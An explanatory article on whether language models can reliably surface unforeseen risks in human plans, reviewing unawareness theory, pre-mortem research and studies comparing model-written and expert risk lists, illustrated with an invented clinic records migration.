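# Can language models reliably surface the unknown unknowns in human plans?

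## What is an unknown unknown in a plan?

An unknown unknown in a plan is a real risk that the planner has not considered at all. It differs from a risk that she has considered and judged unlikely. If she has thought of a power cut and dismissed it, she can still change her mind or rent a generator, but she cannot deliberately prepare for a risk she has never thought of.

Project managers look for such risks with checklists, outside reviewers and group exercises. People now also use language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to what users type. In particular, they ask the models to run pre-mortems and to play devil's advocate. In a pre-mortem, the user pastes in the plan, tells the model to assume that it has already failed, and asks for the causes. A devil's advocate argues against the view that a person or group favours. Unlike a pre-mortem,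 which produces a list of risks, a devil's advocate can argue very well from facts that everyone already knows, without naming a new risk.

In this invented example, a group of four clinics plans to move its patient records from an old computer system to a new one over one weekend. The operations manager's written plan is to export the records on Friday evening, import them on Saturday, run checks on Sunday and open the clinics at eight on Monday. She has listed six risks, including a power cut and a slow import.

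### Unknown to whom?

Whether a risk is an unknown unknown depends on whose knowledge is in question. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) defines an unknown as any feature of the world that a given person lacks knowledge of. It is a known unknown if the person is aware of that gap at the relevant time, such as when weighing a course of action, and an unknown unknown if not.

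Their illustration is roulette. An American wheel has a pocket marked 00 and a European wheel does not. A gambler who has only ever heard of the European game sits down at an American table: 00 can come up, and she has not imagined it. Another gambler knows both games but wrongly believes that this wheel is European, so she has imagined 00 and ruled it out. Both will be surprised by the same ball. But the gambler who ruled 00 out needs evidence about the wheel, while the other first needs to hear that such a pocket exists. (Strictly, Faulkner and colleagues would call the next spin a known unknown with an unimagined outcome inside it. For a planner the distinction matters little, since either way the risk is missing from her list.)

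Some definitions of an unknown unknown depend on what other people know, as well as what the planner knows. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a "black swan" as an extreme event that is surprising relative to one's knowledge, and distinguishes three kinds: unknown unknowns, "unknown knowns", which others know and we do not, and events that we judge to have a negligible probability. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, object that such a broad concept can lead to bad risk management, and would use the term black swan only for unknown unknowns. If we define unknown unknowns relative to the planner, they include Aven's unknown knowns but not his negligible events. Including unknown knowns matters here because a language model, trained on other people's writing, might supply risks that others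 have written about.

The idea of unknown unknowns dates back to at least the 1950s. In 1955 two American psychologists, Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham, drew the Johari window, a grid that sorts facts about a person by whether she knows them and whether others do. One pane, the blind spot, holds what others can see and she cannot. Engineers were using the phrase "unknown unknowns" in the same decade, and by the late 1960s the American defence industry had shortened it to "unk-unks". Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous on 12 February 2002. In the transcript of CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asks him whether any evidence shows that Iraq had tried to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, or was willing to. Rumsfeld replies with known knowns, known unknowns and "the ones we don't know we don't know". Another reporter later protests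 that the question was about what evidence he had, which could be known. The protest was fair, because officials in Baghdad presumably knew whether they had tried, and Rumsfeld knew what he had read.

### Four places where the knowledge can be

Browning (2019), in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, holds that many unknown unknowns, perhaps most, were knowable in advance. Kim (2012), in *Characterizing unknown unknowns*, likewise found that many unidentified risks in projects were not truly unidentifiable. A reader of Browning's article raised the concern that, after a failure, people readily persuade themselves that it could have been foreseen. Browning answered that in many cases somebody did know the fact at the time, but it never reached the person who decided. This is a fair answer, but it covers only risks that somebody knew about. There are four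 possibilities for where the knowledge was when the manager wrote her plan, and a text-trained model's access to it differs in each.

The risk may be recorded somewhere, but the planner overlooked it. For example, page 212 of the new system's manual might say that the import tool drops allergy warnings typed as free text, and the manager has not read that page. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives a real case, borrowed from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house and did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. Any official in the planning office could have told him. A model can in principle find this kind of risk because the text exists. It may have been in the training data, the model may be able to search for it, or the manager may paste the manual in. Even so, the model may not mention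 the note when someone asks a general question about the weekend.

A planner may also miss a risk because a colleague knows about it and has not said so. The receptionist at one clinic keeps the list of patients due for a repeat blood test in a spreadsheet on her own computer, because the reminders in the old system stopped working years ago. The export from that system will miss the list. Browning reports that investigations after space shuttle disasters, train derailments and cost overruns commonly turn up a fact that someone knew but had not shared, and he partly blames workplaces that punish people for reporting bad news. A model's training text won't include this receptionist's spreadsheet, but it does include many accounts of other offices where staff kept private lists, so the model can suggest that the manager ask each receptionist what she keeps outside the system. The suggestion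 helps only if the manager asks.

A risk may also become apparent only when someone combines facts that different people hold. Suppose the laboratory liaison knows that test results arrive electronically on Saturday night, and the contractor knows that the old system's inbox closes on Friday evening and rejects anything sent later. Neither fact is alarming until someone puts them together and sees that the weekend's test results will go missing. Browning lists unforeseen interactions among known elements as a separate source of unknown unknowns, and one of his readers added that the whole can fail even when every component works as intended. A model given both facts can infer the problem, which may give it an advantage over colleagues who never read each other's documents. Without these local facts, it can only suggest checking what arrives during the changeover.

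The remaining possibility is that no record yet points to the risk. Suppose the new software has a fault that appears only when four sites merge their patient numbers at once, and no earlier customer has done that. Karni and Vierø (2010) give a similar historical example in *Reverse Bayesianism*. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the beds, the ants and the fever, but it did not occur to them that their precaution was spreading the disease. A model may still guess such a risk, since it can combine ideas that nobody has combined before. But nothing in the text distinguishes the right guess from a hundred wrong ones, and a warning that new software may contain faults applies to every such project, so it is of little use to the manager. Somebody has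 to produce new evidence. A rehearsal with copied data would provide it, and a close reading of the program's code, by a person or a model, might too.

Knowledge can easily move between these categories. Once the receptionist mentions her spreadsheet in an email that the model receives, her private knowledge has become a record.

### Why the planner cannot put a number on it

Risk managers usually give each risk a probability and a cost. Economists and logicians who study unawareness have explained why this fails for a risk that nobody on the team has thought of. Schipper (2014) defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. The usual theory of choice under uncertainty starts with a complete list of the ways the world might turn out, assigns them probabilities that add up to one, and rules some out as information arrives. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum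 (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that such a list can shrink but cannot grow. A manager who puts the chance of losing test results at zero gives her colleagues an estimate they can dispute, which she cannot do if she has never thought of the possibility.

Dekel and colleagues showed that, in the usual models of knowledge, nobody can be unaware of anything if unawareness meets three conditions that each sound harmless. First, a person who is unaware of a possibility does not know that it is true, and does not know that she does not know it. Second, she can never know, of a specific possibility, that she is unaware of it. Third, if she is unaware of a possibility, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. If the manager is unaware of the lost test results, then by the third condition she is also unaware of her unawareness, and by the first she does not know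 that she does not know of it. But by the second condition, she does not know of her unawareness in any state on the list. In the usual models, people know whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she does not know of it, which is a contradiction.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes that Dekel and colleagues proved such a general result. It distinguishes three notions of awareness, at most one of which standard state-space models cannot represent. This disagreement is about which formal models are adequate, and it changes little for the planner. She may well know that she has missed something, as Dekel and colleagues allow, but she cannot know what it is.

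That much knowledge is still useful. Steele and Stefansson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that new awareness always comes as a surprise, but people learn which situations tend to bring it. Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. A manager in that position can keep money and staff in reserve without specifying their use, as Browning also advises. She can also ask someone else to read the plan, and the case for asking a language model starts from that option.

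Under Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, a newly discovered possibility reduces the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion. Suppose the manager gave a smooth opening on Monday an 80% chance and a late one 20%. She then learns of a third outcome, an on-time opening with allergy warnings missing, and gives it 10%. The old figures shrink by a tenth, to 72% and 18%, so a smooth opening remains four times as likely as a late one. If the new possibility has probability δ, each old probability *p* becomes (1 − δ)*p*. Chakravarty and colleagues cite an experiment that fits the rule, but the rule looks wrong in some cases. A manager who learns that the import tool drops allergy warnings may reasonably trust the supplier less and raise the odds of a late opening too. Karni and Vierø also acknowledge that their theory does not predict δ. So even when a model names a risk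 the manager could not have found herself, she still has to decide how likely it is.

### Counting what a reviewer finds

Judging a reviewer, human or machine, requires counting. Suppose the clinics' plan has exactly ten real risks. Six are on the manager's list, and she has not considered the other four: the dropped allergy warnings, the receptionist's spreadsheet, the rejected test results and the fault in the merger of patient numbers. She gives a model the plan, the contractor's notes and the laboratory's timetable. The model returns twenty warnings. Eight each identify a different real risk, and the other twelve are false alarms.

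Recall is the share of the real risks that a reviewer finds, here eight out of ten, or 80%. Precision is the share of the warnings that point to real risks, here eight out of twenty, or 40%. The other twelve are false alarms, which are warnings about something that is not a real or material problem for the plan. One of them might concern a data licence that the clinics already hold. A warning about a power cut still counts as correct if the danger was real when the manager wrote the plan, even if the power never fails.

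The 80% figure overstates how well the model finds unknown unknowns, because six of its eight hits were already on the manager's list. Of the four risks she had not considered, it found two, the allergy warnings and the test results, so its recall on unknown unknowns was 50%. A reviewer could score 60% overall by handing the manager's own list back to her. These percentages can be calculated only because the example is invented and comes with a complete list of the true risks, which no real project has. Testers instead plant flaws or wait to see what goes wrong, but neither method measures coverage, the share of all real risks that a list contains, including those nobody has yet named.

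### What "reliably" would require

To surface unknown unknowns reliably, a model would need high recall on the risks that the planner had not already considered. How high depends on the stakes. Finding half of them would help a manager who would otherwise find none, but it would not be enough to justify cancelling the Sunday checks.

The false alarms would have to take up a tolerable amount of the manager's time. If each of the twelve takes ten minutes to rule out, she loses two hours, which is worth it to catch a missing allergy warning. Two hundred would take more than thirty hours, and she would probably stop reading long before the end, perhaps before she reached the real problem.

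The results would also have to be stable across runs and wordings. Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same request can produce different lists. If a given risk turns up in half of all runs, a manager who asks once has an even chance of hearing about it. Asking five times would raise that to about 97%, if the runs were independent. For a risk that turns up in one run out of twenty, five runs give only about a 23% chance, and every extra run adds false alarms. A stable list may still be incomplete, because there may be risks that the model never names, however often she asks.

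Wording is harder to pin down because a question can be phrased in endless ways. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, describes one way to measure its effect, which is to ask the same question in five wordings and compute how far the answers diverge. The paper tests whether this divergence can reveal unknown unknowns in the model's own knowledge, not a planner's. With Qwen3-14B, using divergence to sort questions into known, known-unknown and unknown-unknown was 44.9% accurate, where chance would give 33.3%. The signal is weak, and the measure would need changing for plans anyway, because two answers can differ in nearly every sentence and name the same risks, or read almost alike except that one leaves out the allergy warnings.

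## Does imagining failure help people, or models, find what a plan has missed?

The psychologist Gary Klein described the pre-mortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a short article for managers. The leader asks the team to imagine that the project has already failed and to say what went wrong, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review.

In Klein's method, the team hears the plan, and then the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends the next few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally not mention for fear of being impolitic. The leader then goes round the room, starting with the project manager, and each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until all the reasons are on record. Afterwards the project manager looks through the list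 for ways to strengthen the plan. A training sheet on the method, *pre mortem*, adds a last step of reviewing the list every three or four months to check whether any of the problems are emerging.

In both of the cases Klein describes at length, somebody in the room already knew about the problem. One team was building software for military planners of air campaigns. One member sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, then wrote in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a senior executive wrote that a research project had failed because there was no time to prepare a business case before a coming corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. McDermott (2023) recalls a smaller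 case from a 2022 class, in which Klein gave participants the day's agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, though McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

So the exercise may work because it gives people permission to speak. In the clinics' plan, it might prompt the receptionist to mention her spreadsheet. But if the manager runs a pre-mortem alone with a language model, the receptionist isn't there. The exercise can then help only if assuming failure brings more causes to mind, or perhaps if it gets more criticism from a model that has learned to please its users.

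### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein's article supports the idea that assuming failure improves thinking with one piece of research, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, imagining that an event had already happened increased people's ability to "correctly identify" the reasons for it by 30%.

*The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence, compares Klein's sentence with the original result. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as a possibility. Mitchell and her colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so their experiment does not support the word "correctly" in Klein's sentence.

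The difference matters in a search for unknown unknowns. Suppose the clinics' manager would list ten causes of failure if asked what might go wrong, and thirteen if told that the weekend had been a disaster. The three extra causes might include the dropped allergy warnings, or they might be three ways of saying that the staff were tired, in which case her recall would stay the same and her precision would fall. The 1989 result is compatible with either possibility.

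Later accounts differ from the source even more than Klein's does. EFCOG's 2017 position paper *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, written for contractors who run American nuclear sites, cites studies showing an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. CUNY's university textbook chapter *Perform a Project “Premortem” to Fix Problems Before They Happen* credits the 30% to imagining what "could go wrong", which is nearly the instruction that did worse in the experiment.

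### Experiments that measured confidence

Most later experiments have tested whether a pre-mortem makes people less sure of a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem.

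In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's plan to make people change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined total failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (d = 0.81, a large effect by the usual convention). In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or with a group made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for a manager who works alone, although an experiment that small could easily miss a real difference.

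Overconfidence is common in planning, so a method that reduces it has some value. But asking people to explain a failure would probably make them less sure of a sound plan too, and they can lose confidence without learning about any new risks. A manager who becomes less sure of her weekend plan might add a few hours of slack on Sunday and still open on Monday without the allergy warnings.

*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all. The participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. The pre-mortem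 lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to try to improve their results, such as by doing research or revising their prediction.

In the clinics, a manager with this bias might write that the internet provider had an outage, but not that she never asked the receptionists what they keep on their own computers. Outside causes can be real risks, and some are unknown unknowns. The bias matters because it makes the manager less likely to list her own omissions, which she is best placed to correct. Klein's version offers some protection because colleagues in the room can name each other's mistakes, whereas the participants in these studies were judging their own individual performance.

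### The torpedo experiment

An experiment published by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff in 2016 comes much closer to measuring recall on unknown unknowns. Collins describes the method in detail. The researchers randomly divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to identify the risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the charge near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

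The scenario came from a real project, and the experimenters knew which serious, hard-to-predict risks that project had missed. A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique each team had used, checked whether each list included those risks. The panel also scored every risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. Teams that used the pre-mortem produced significantly more quality risks and better changes to the plan, and were better at naming the risks the real project had missed.

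This study is the best evidence that a pre-mortem helps people find what a plan has missed, but it has three weaknesses. It used only one scenario. With four to six people in a team, there were between 17 and 25 teams, so each technique had only about ten. The size of the pre-mortem's advantage is also unclear. The abstract of Gallop's dissertation, on which the study in *How to Catch a Black Swan* is based, reports that the pre-mortem did better "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it did not do better in others. Neither the abstract nor Collins's account gives effect sizes.

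Much of the advantage might have come from having people write silently, rather than from having them imagine failure. In a pre-mortem people write alone before anyone speaks, whereas in ordinary brainstorming they usually call out ideas from the start. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people working alone. EFCOG observes that the most vocal members tend to dominate a conventional session. Gallop and his colleagues themselves credited the way the method brings out differing views and counters "deliberate ignorance" in a team. If they are right, we can learn little from the experiment about a single model, because it has no team whose differing views could be brought out.

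EFCOG's paper reports that staff at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina, ran 39 pre-mortems on real projects over almost eight years. They identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session and a maximum of 60. A session took about three hours. The pre-mortems produced 313 of the 425 risks (74%) in the project risk registers, and later reviews of each part of the project added the other 112.

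The 74% is a share of the risks that somebody eventually found, not of all the risks in the plan. It also favours the pre-mortem, which came first and so got the credit for every risk that the later review would also have found. The 112 risks added later are perhaps more informative. They included about the same proportion of serious risks as the pre-mortem's list, so the pre-mortem had been no better at finding serious risks than minor ones. EFCOG suggests that the later reviewers did well because they knew more about the project by then, or because they worked from lists of risk topics.

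### Does the same wording help a model?

A user can easily test the wording on a model by changing a sentence in the prompt. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this for forecasts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, and compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations, one of which was a pre-mortem.

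They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on that question, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 overall. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The pre-mortem improved the score by 0.008, which was not statistically significant. In a second round, which also included OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, the researchers combined the pre-mortem with a request to imagine different scenarios. The score worsened by 0.004, which was also not statistically significant.

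This is quite different from reviewing a plan. The study scored one number per question, not the model's reasons. A model could name the rejected laboratory results for the first time and still give the clinics the same odds of opening on schedule. The models are also about two years old, and the prompts were worded more mildly than Klein's. One of the combined prompts asked the model to explain both a future in which the event had definitely happened and one in which it definitely had not, so the effects of the two stories may have partly cancelled out. The null result still makes it less likely that imagining a failure greatly improves a model's judgement in general.

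In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models to think about failure before answering. In what they describe as pre-mortem reasoning, the model lists the harms its answer might cause, analyses their consequences, and then writes an answer that avoids them. The researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write examples of this reasoning, with an average of 2.4 harms per query. They trained smaller models on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward safe final answers.

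The answers did become safer. AI judges rated answers to 2,652 harmful requests in law, finance and medicine on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, scored 3.12 with no special instructions, 2.02 when a prompt told it to list harms first, and 1.22 after the full training. The same two training stages without the lists of harms lowered the score to 1.62, so ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement.

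The judges rated the model's own answer, and the reward depended only on that answer, so training did not directly reward the model for making its list of harms complete. Two or three harms may be enough to stop it from giving dangerous medical advice. But the clinics' plan has ten real risks, and the manager needs the ones missing from her list.

### Checking a plan step by step

More recent work has models look for faults in their own plans rather than people's. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) had six models write instructions for a simulated kitchen and looked for latent failures, which are mistakes that let the plan run but spoil the result. For example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board and later cuts salad vegetables on it without washing the board first. The simulator tracks contamination and similar changes, so it can detect failures that are invisible in the text of the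 plan. With ordinary prompts, between 29% and 56% of the plans contained a latent failure. Telling the models to reason explicitly about the state of the kitchen before each action reduced latent failures by up to 72%.

In a second method, the model drafted a plan and then corrected it against a checklist that covered food safety, appliance safety and missing steps, among other things. The share of plans with a latent failure fell from 56% to 14% for GPT-5.4 and from 29% to 16% for Claude Opus 4.6. For Gemini 3 Flash it fell only from 32% to 29%, and the average number of latent failures per plan rose from 0.50 to 0.74.

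Both methods give the model a more definite job than assuming that dinner was a disaster, and the first would suit the clinics' weekend quite well. If the manager asks what each system holds and accepts after every step, a model with the laboratory's timetable has a good chance of finding that Saturday's results arrive after the old inbox has closed. The checklist is harder to apply to the clinics, because its author knew what kinds of fault to expect in a kitchen. A planner can't write an entry for a risk she has never thought of, although she can borrow a checklist from earlier projects.

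The instructions can also limit what a model reports. *PreFlect* (2026) describes an AI agent that criticises its own plan before acting on it. The prompt tells the model to flag at most two critical errors and ignore minor ones. This makes sense for an agent that has to proceed with its task. But if the clinics' manager used the same prompt, the model would report at most two of her four unknown unknowns, however good it was.

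### Asking in advance or working it through

In a pre-mortem, a model has to name in advance what will turn out to matter. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that ability in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's separate attempts at the same forecast disagree, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They asked models to predict the cruxes of 59 college basketball games and 15 public forecasting questions. They then had models make each forecast many times and extracted the points on which the attempts differed.

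To compare the predicted cruxes with the actual ones, they pooled the two lists, grouped the paraphrases, and counted how many groups contained items from both. They then randomly shuffled the predicted and actual labels and counted again. The real lists overlapped less than the shuffled ones, so the predictions were worse than chance. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, while one actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a particular earlier game. Before predicting the cruxes, the model had read the same scouting reports it used for the forecasts, so it didn't lack information.

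These cruxes are points on which a model's answers differ between attempts, and they may not decide the game. A danger that every attempt mentions would not count as a crux. Still, the result suggests that a model asked for the key issues in advance tends to list different, and perhaps vaguer, ones from those that come up when it works through the case. Working through a case once was better than asking in advance, but typically missed many cruxes. In the basketball data, five attempts found 61% of the cruxes that all nine found, and the total was still growing at nine. For the clinics, this favours having the model go through the weekend from start to finish several times and comparing the accounts, which is slower than asking once why the weekend failed.

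None of this work compares "it has failed, why?" with "what could go wrong?" on the same human plans, and no 2026 experiment appears to have done so. A simple test would give each model both wordings several times, on plans with known flaws, and count how many of the flaws it named. The testers would also have to hold the number of warnings equal, because Mitchell's volunteers gave more reasons when the event was certain, and a model may do the same. If a longer list is the only benefit, the manager could get it by asking for thirteen risks instead of ten.

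## How do risk lists written by models compare with lists written by people?

In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) made an early comparison of GPT-4's evaluation of a plan with students' evaluations of the same plan. It was a qualitative case study of how similar the reasons for failure were, and they presented it as a first step, so a planner cannot use it to decide whose list to prefer. In other studies, experts have scored the lists or checked them against a list written by experts.

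### GPT-4 against 16 construction experts

In the spring of 2023, Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen (2024, *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*) compared GPT-4 with sixteen people from Finnish construction companies, who had between 4 and 39 years of experience. They invented a project to renovate a 1930s health centre in a crowded part of Helsinki, at a fixed price and entirely within 2024, while part of the centre stayed in use. The participants and GPT-4 each listed the risks, analysed the most critical ones and explained how they would control them, all in Finnish. Each reviewer then scored two human answers and the model's answer from 1 to 10, without knowing that an AI had taken part.

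GPT-4 averaged 8.6 and the experts 5.7, and no expert averaged higher than the model. The model's lead was smallest in identifying risks (8.2 to 6.1) and about three points in analysing and controlling them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 again in December 2023, it covered similar risks, so the first answer was probably not a fluke.

Many reviewers praised the breadth of the model's answer, but several found it impersonal. One suspected it came from a generic list of project risks, and another said most of it would apply to any project. The harshest reviewer complained that it left out the usability of the workspace and the safety of people other than site staff, although the description said the health centre would stay partly open. Reviewers often found the human answers too short, but they praised some for identifying risks specific to this site.

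The comparison favoured the model in two ways. First, the experts were volunteers filling in an online form, and Nyqvist and colleagues acknowledge that limited time and motivation may have affected their answers. People with a real contract at stake would probably write more. Second, the experts worked alone, whereas a construction company would normally pool what its staff know. Merging the sixteen experts' lists might have produced a broader list than GPT-4's, but the researchers did not test this.

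### A courthouse and four robots

Researchers have given more recent models much more material to work from. *Intelligent Risk Identification in Construction Projects* (2026) describes a test on a planned court complex in Zagreb, in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received a technical specification of about 606 pages and listed the risks in four phases of the project. No risk register existed for comparison. Three outside experts, from Croatia, Germany and the United States, read the specification and answered a 30-item questionnaire about the models' lists.

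Some of the risks were specific. Gemini listed the need to keep the courts working without interruption while builders moved the two transformer stations that supplied their power. It also listed the design of a deep underground garage, which rested on only nine boreholes. It found the first risk by combining two facts from a very long document, which is also how someone would discover that the clinics' weekend test results will go missing.

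All three experts rated the lists very or extremely useful as a starting point but said they trusted them only moderately. Each said the lists mainly lacked context or practical constraints. One said the models had missed possible conflicts between what the building's users wanted and what the funding authority would allow, which the expert considered a primary cause of early contract disputes. Another warned that the lists' detailed, convincing style could mislead a reader who did not check the content.

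The rest of the validation was poorly suited to finding unknown unknowns. The researchers checked whether the three models agreed, whether the risks matched patterns in the construction literature, and whether the specification supported them. A risk that only one model noticed, and that nobody had written about, would do badly on the first two checks even if it were real. The prompts also gave away some of the answers. For the closing phase, for example, the researchers told the models to focus on delays to the building's use permit.

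Even when a model lists a risk, it may rate it differently from an expert. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated cybersecurity risks lower on average than human experts did. A planner who accepts such ratings without checking them may dismiss a risk she first learned about from the model.

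In *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking directly about unknown unknowns. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o, o1 Preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the requirements for four industrial systems: a robot that dismantles laptops, a group of warehouse robots, an autonomous vessel and a robot that loads machines. The models answered seven questions about sources of uncertainty, their effects and possible remedies. Eight practitioners, one senior and one junior from each project, then rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

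The practitioners agreed with between 63% and 88% of the answers, depending on the project and the model. In the discussion afterwards, they all said that the uncertainties were realistic and that some were valuable ones they had not considered before. This is direct testimony that models can point out risks that people have missed. But Sartaj and colleagues took only informal notes of the discussion and did not count the new uncertainties, so the proportion that were new is unknown.

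The agreement figures are also hard to interpret because some practitioners had worked only on development and others only on testing or operations. When an answer concerned a phase they did not know, they disagreed with it or stayed neutral, so they may have marked down some of the risks that were newest to them. The clinics' manager might do the same with a warning about laboratory inboxes if she has never dealt with one, so the laboratory liaison would be a better judge of it.

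### Comparisons from hazard analysis

Safety engineers have formal methods for listing what can go wrong, and researchers can compare a model's list with the worksheets these methods produce. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for example, a team works through a plant's piping diagram and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature departed from the design.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini each produce a worksheet from the same diagram, and compared the results with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity on F1, which combines precision and recall, but only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios they generated were valid. HAZOP worksheets repeat the same technical phrases, which may explain how a model could match most of the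 expert's wording and still get the accidents wrong. Similarity to an expert's list is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the expert's hazards.

Several other studies have used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which engineers list every command in a system and ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tried ChatGPT on a car's emergency brake and an electricity system, and concluded that it was not reliable enough without human intervention. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out the analysis alone.

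Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported much better results with GPT-4o in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. Annotators judged 39 of its 50 unsafe commands for an aircraft's wheel brakes and 49 of its 50 accident scenarios correct and useful. But the prompt included example hazards from other systems in the STPA handbook, and 22 of the scenarios concerned those hazards. In one of them, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators marked all 22 correct and useful, although an engineer working on brakes could not use them. Excluding them leaves 27 of the 50 that were judged correct and useful. The researchers also did not check what the model had left out.

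A program can make a model more systematic. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of command and type of failure. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. For the clinics, a slot for "laboratory results arrive too late" would probably expose the problem with the old inbox. But the tool makes the slots from a description of the system that the model itself writes. If that description leaves out the receptionist's spreadsheet, the tool makes no slot for it, and the finished analysis can look exhaustive without mentioning the patients due for a repeat blood test.

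### What a model adds to a person's list

For a planner who uses both lists, what the model adds matters more than whose list is better. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about laboratory safety, where a hazard gets through only if the person and the model both miss it. In its example, a researcher spots 80% of the hazards and a model spots a different but overlapping 70%. If their misses were independent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the hazards would get past both, compared with the 20% that the researcher misses alone.

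The model's misses may well not be independent of the researcher's. The share of hazards that get through could be anywhere from zero, if the model catches everything the researcher misses, to 20%, if it catches none of it. In the second case the model adds nothing, despite its 70% recall. The paper predicts a large gain because models do not get tired or grow used to bad practice. That is a good reason to expect help with lapses, such as forgetting to book someone for the Sunday checks, but a weaker one when the risk is missing from the records and the manager has not thought of it either.

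Models have reportedly made real additions to risk lists outside the robotics projects too. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of research on failure analysis, a 2025 study by Xu found that ChatGPT identified ways a product could fail that human analysts had missed. Such reports show that models can add to human lists, but not how much they add or how many failures the model and the analysts both missed.

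Consulting several models may add less than consulting several people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and experts assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to emphasise the same limitations in a paper, while the experts generally gave different, complementary ones. GPT-5 scored the overlap, and similarities in how models write may have raised the models' scores. Still, if the same is true of plans, the agreement between the three models in Zagreb is poor evidence that their lists were complete, and the clinics' manager might learn more from a second colleague than from a second model.

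### Why the lists are broad and generic

A model that knows only that four clinics are changing their records system can do little better than list the common problems with these changes, such as staff training, backups and data quality. These are sensible guesses, but nothing in the plan points to the receptionist's spreadsheet, which is a risk at only one desk.

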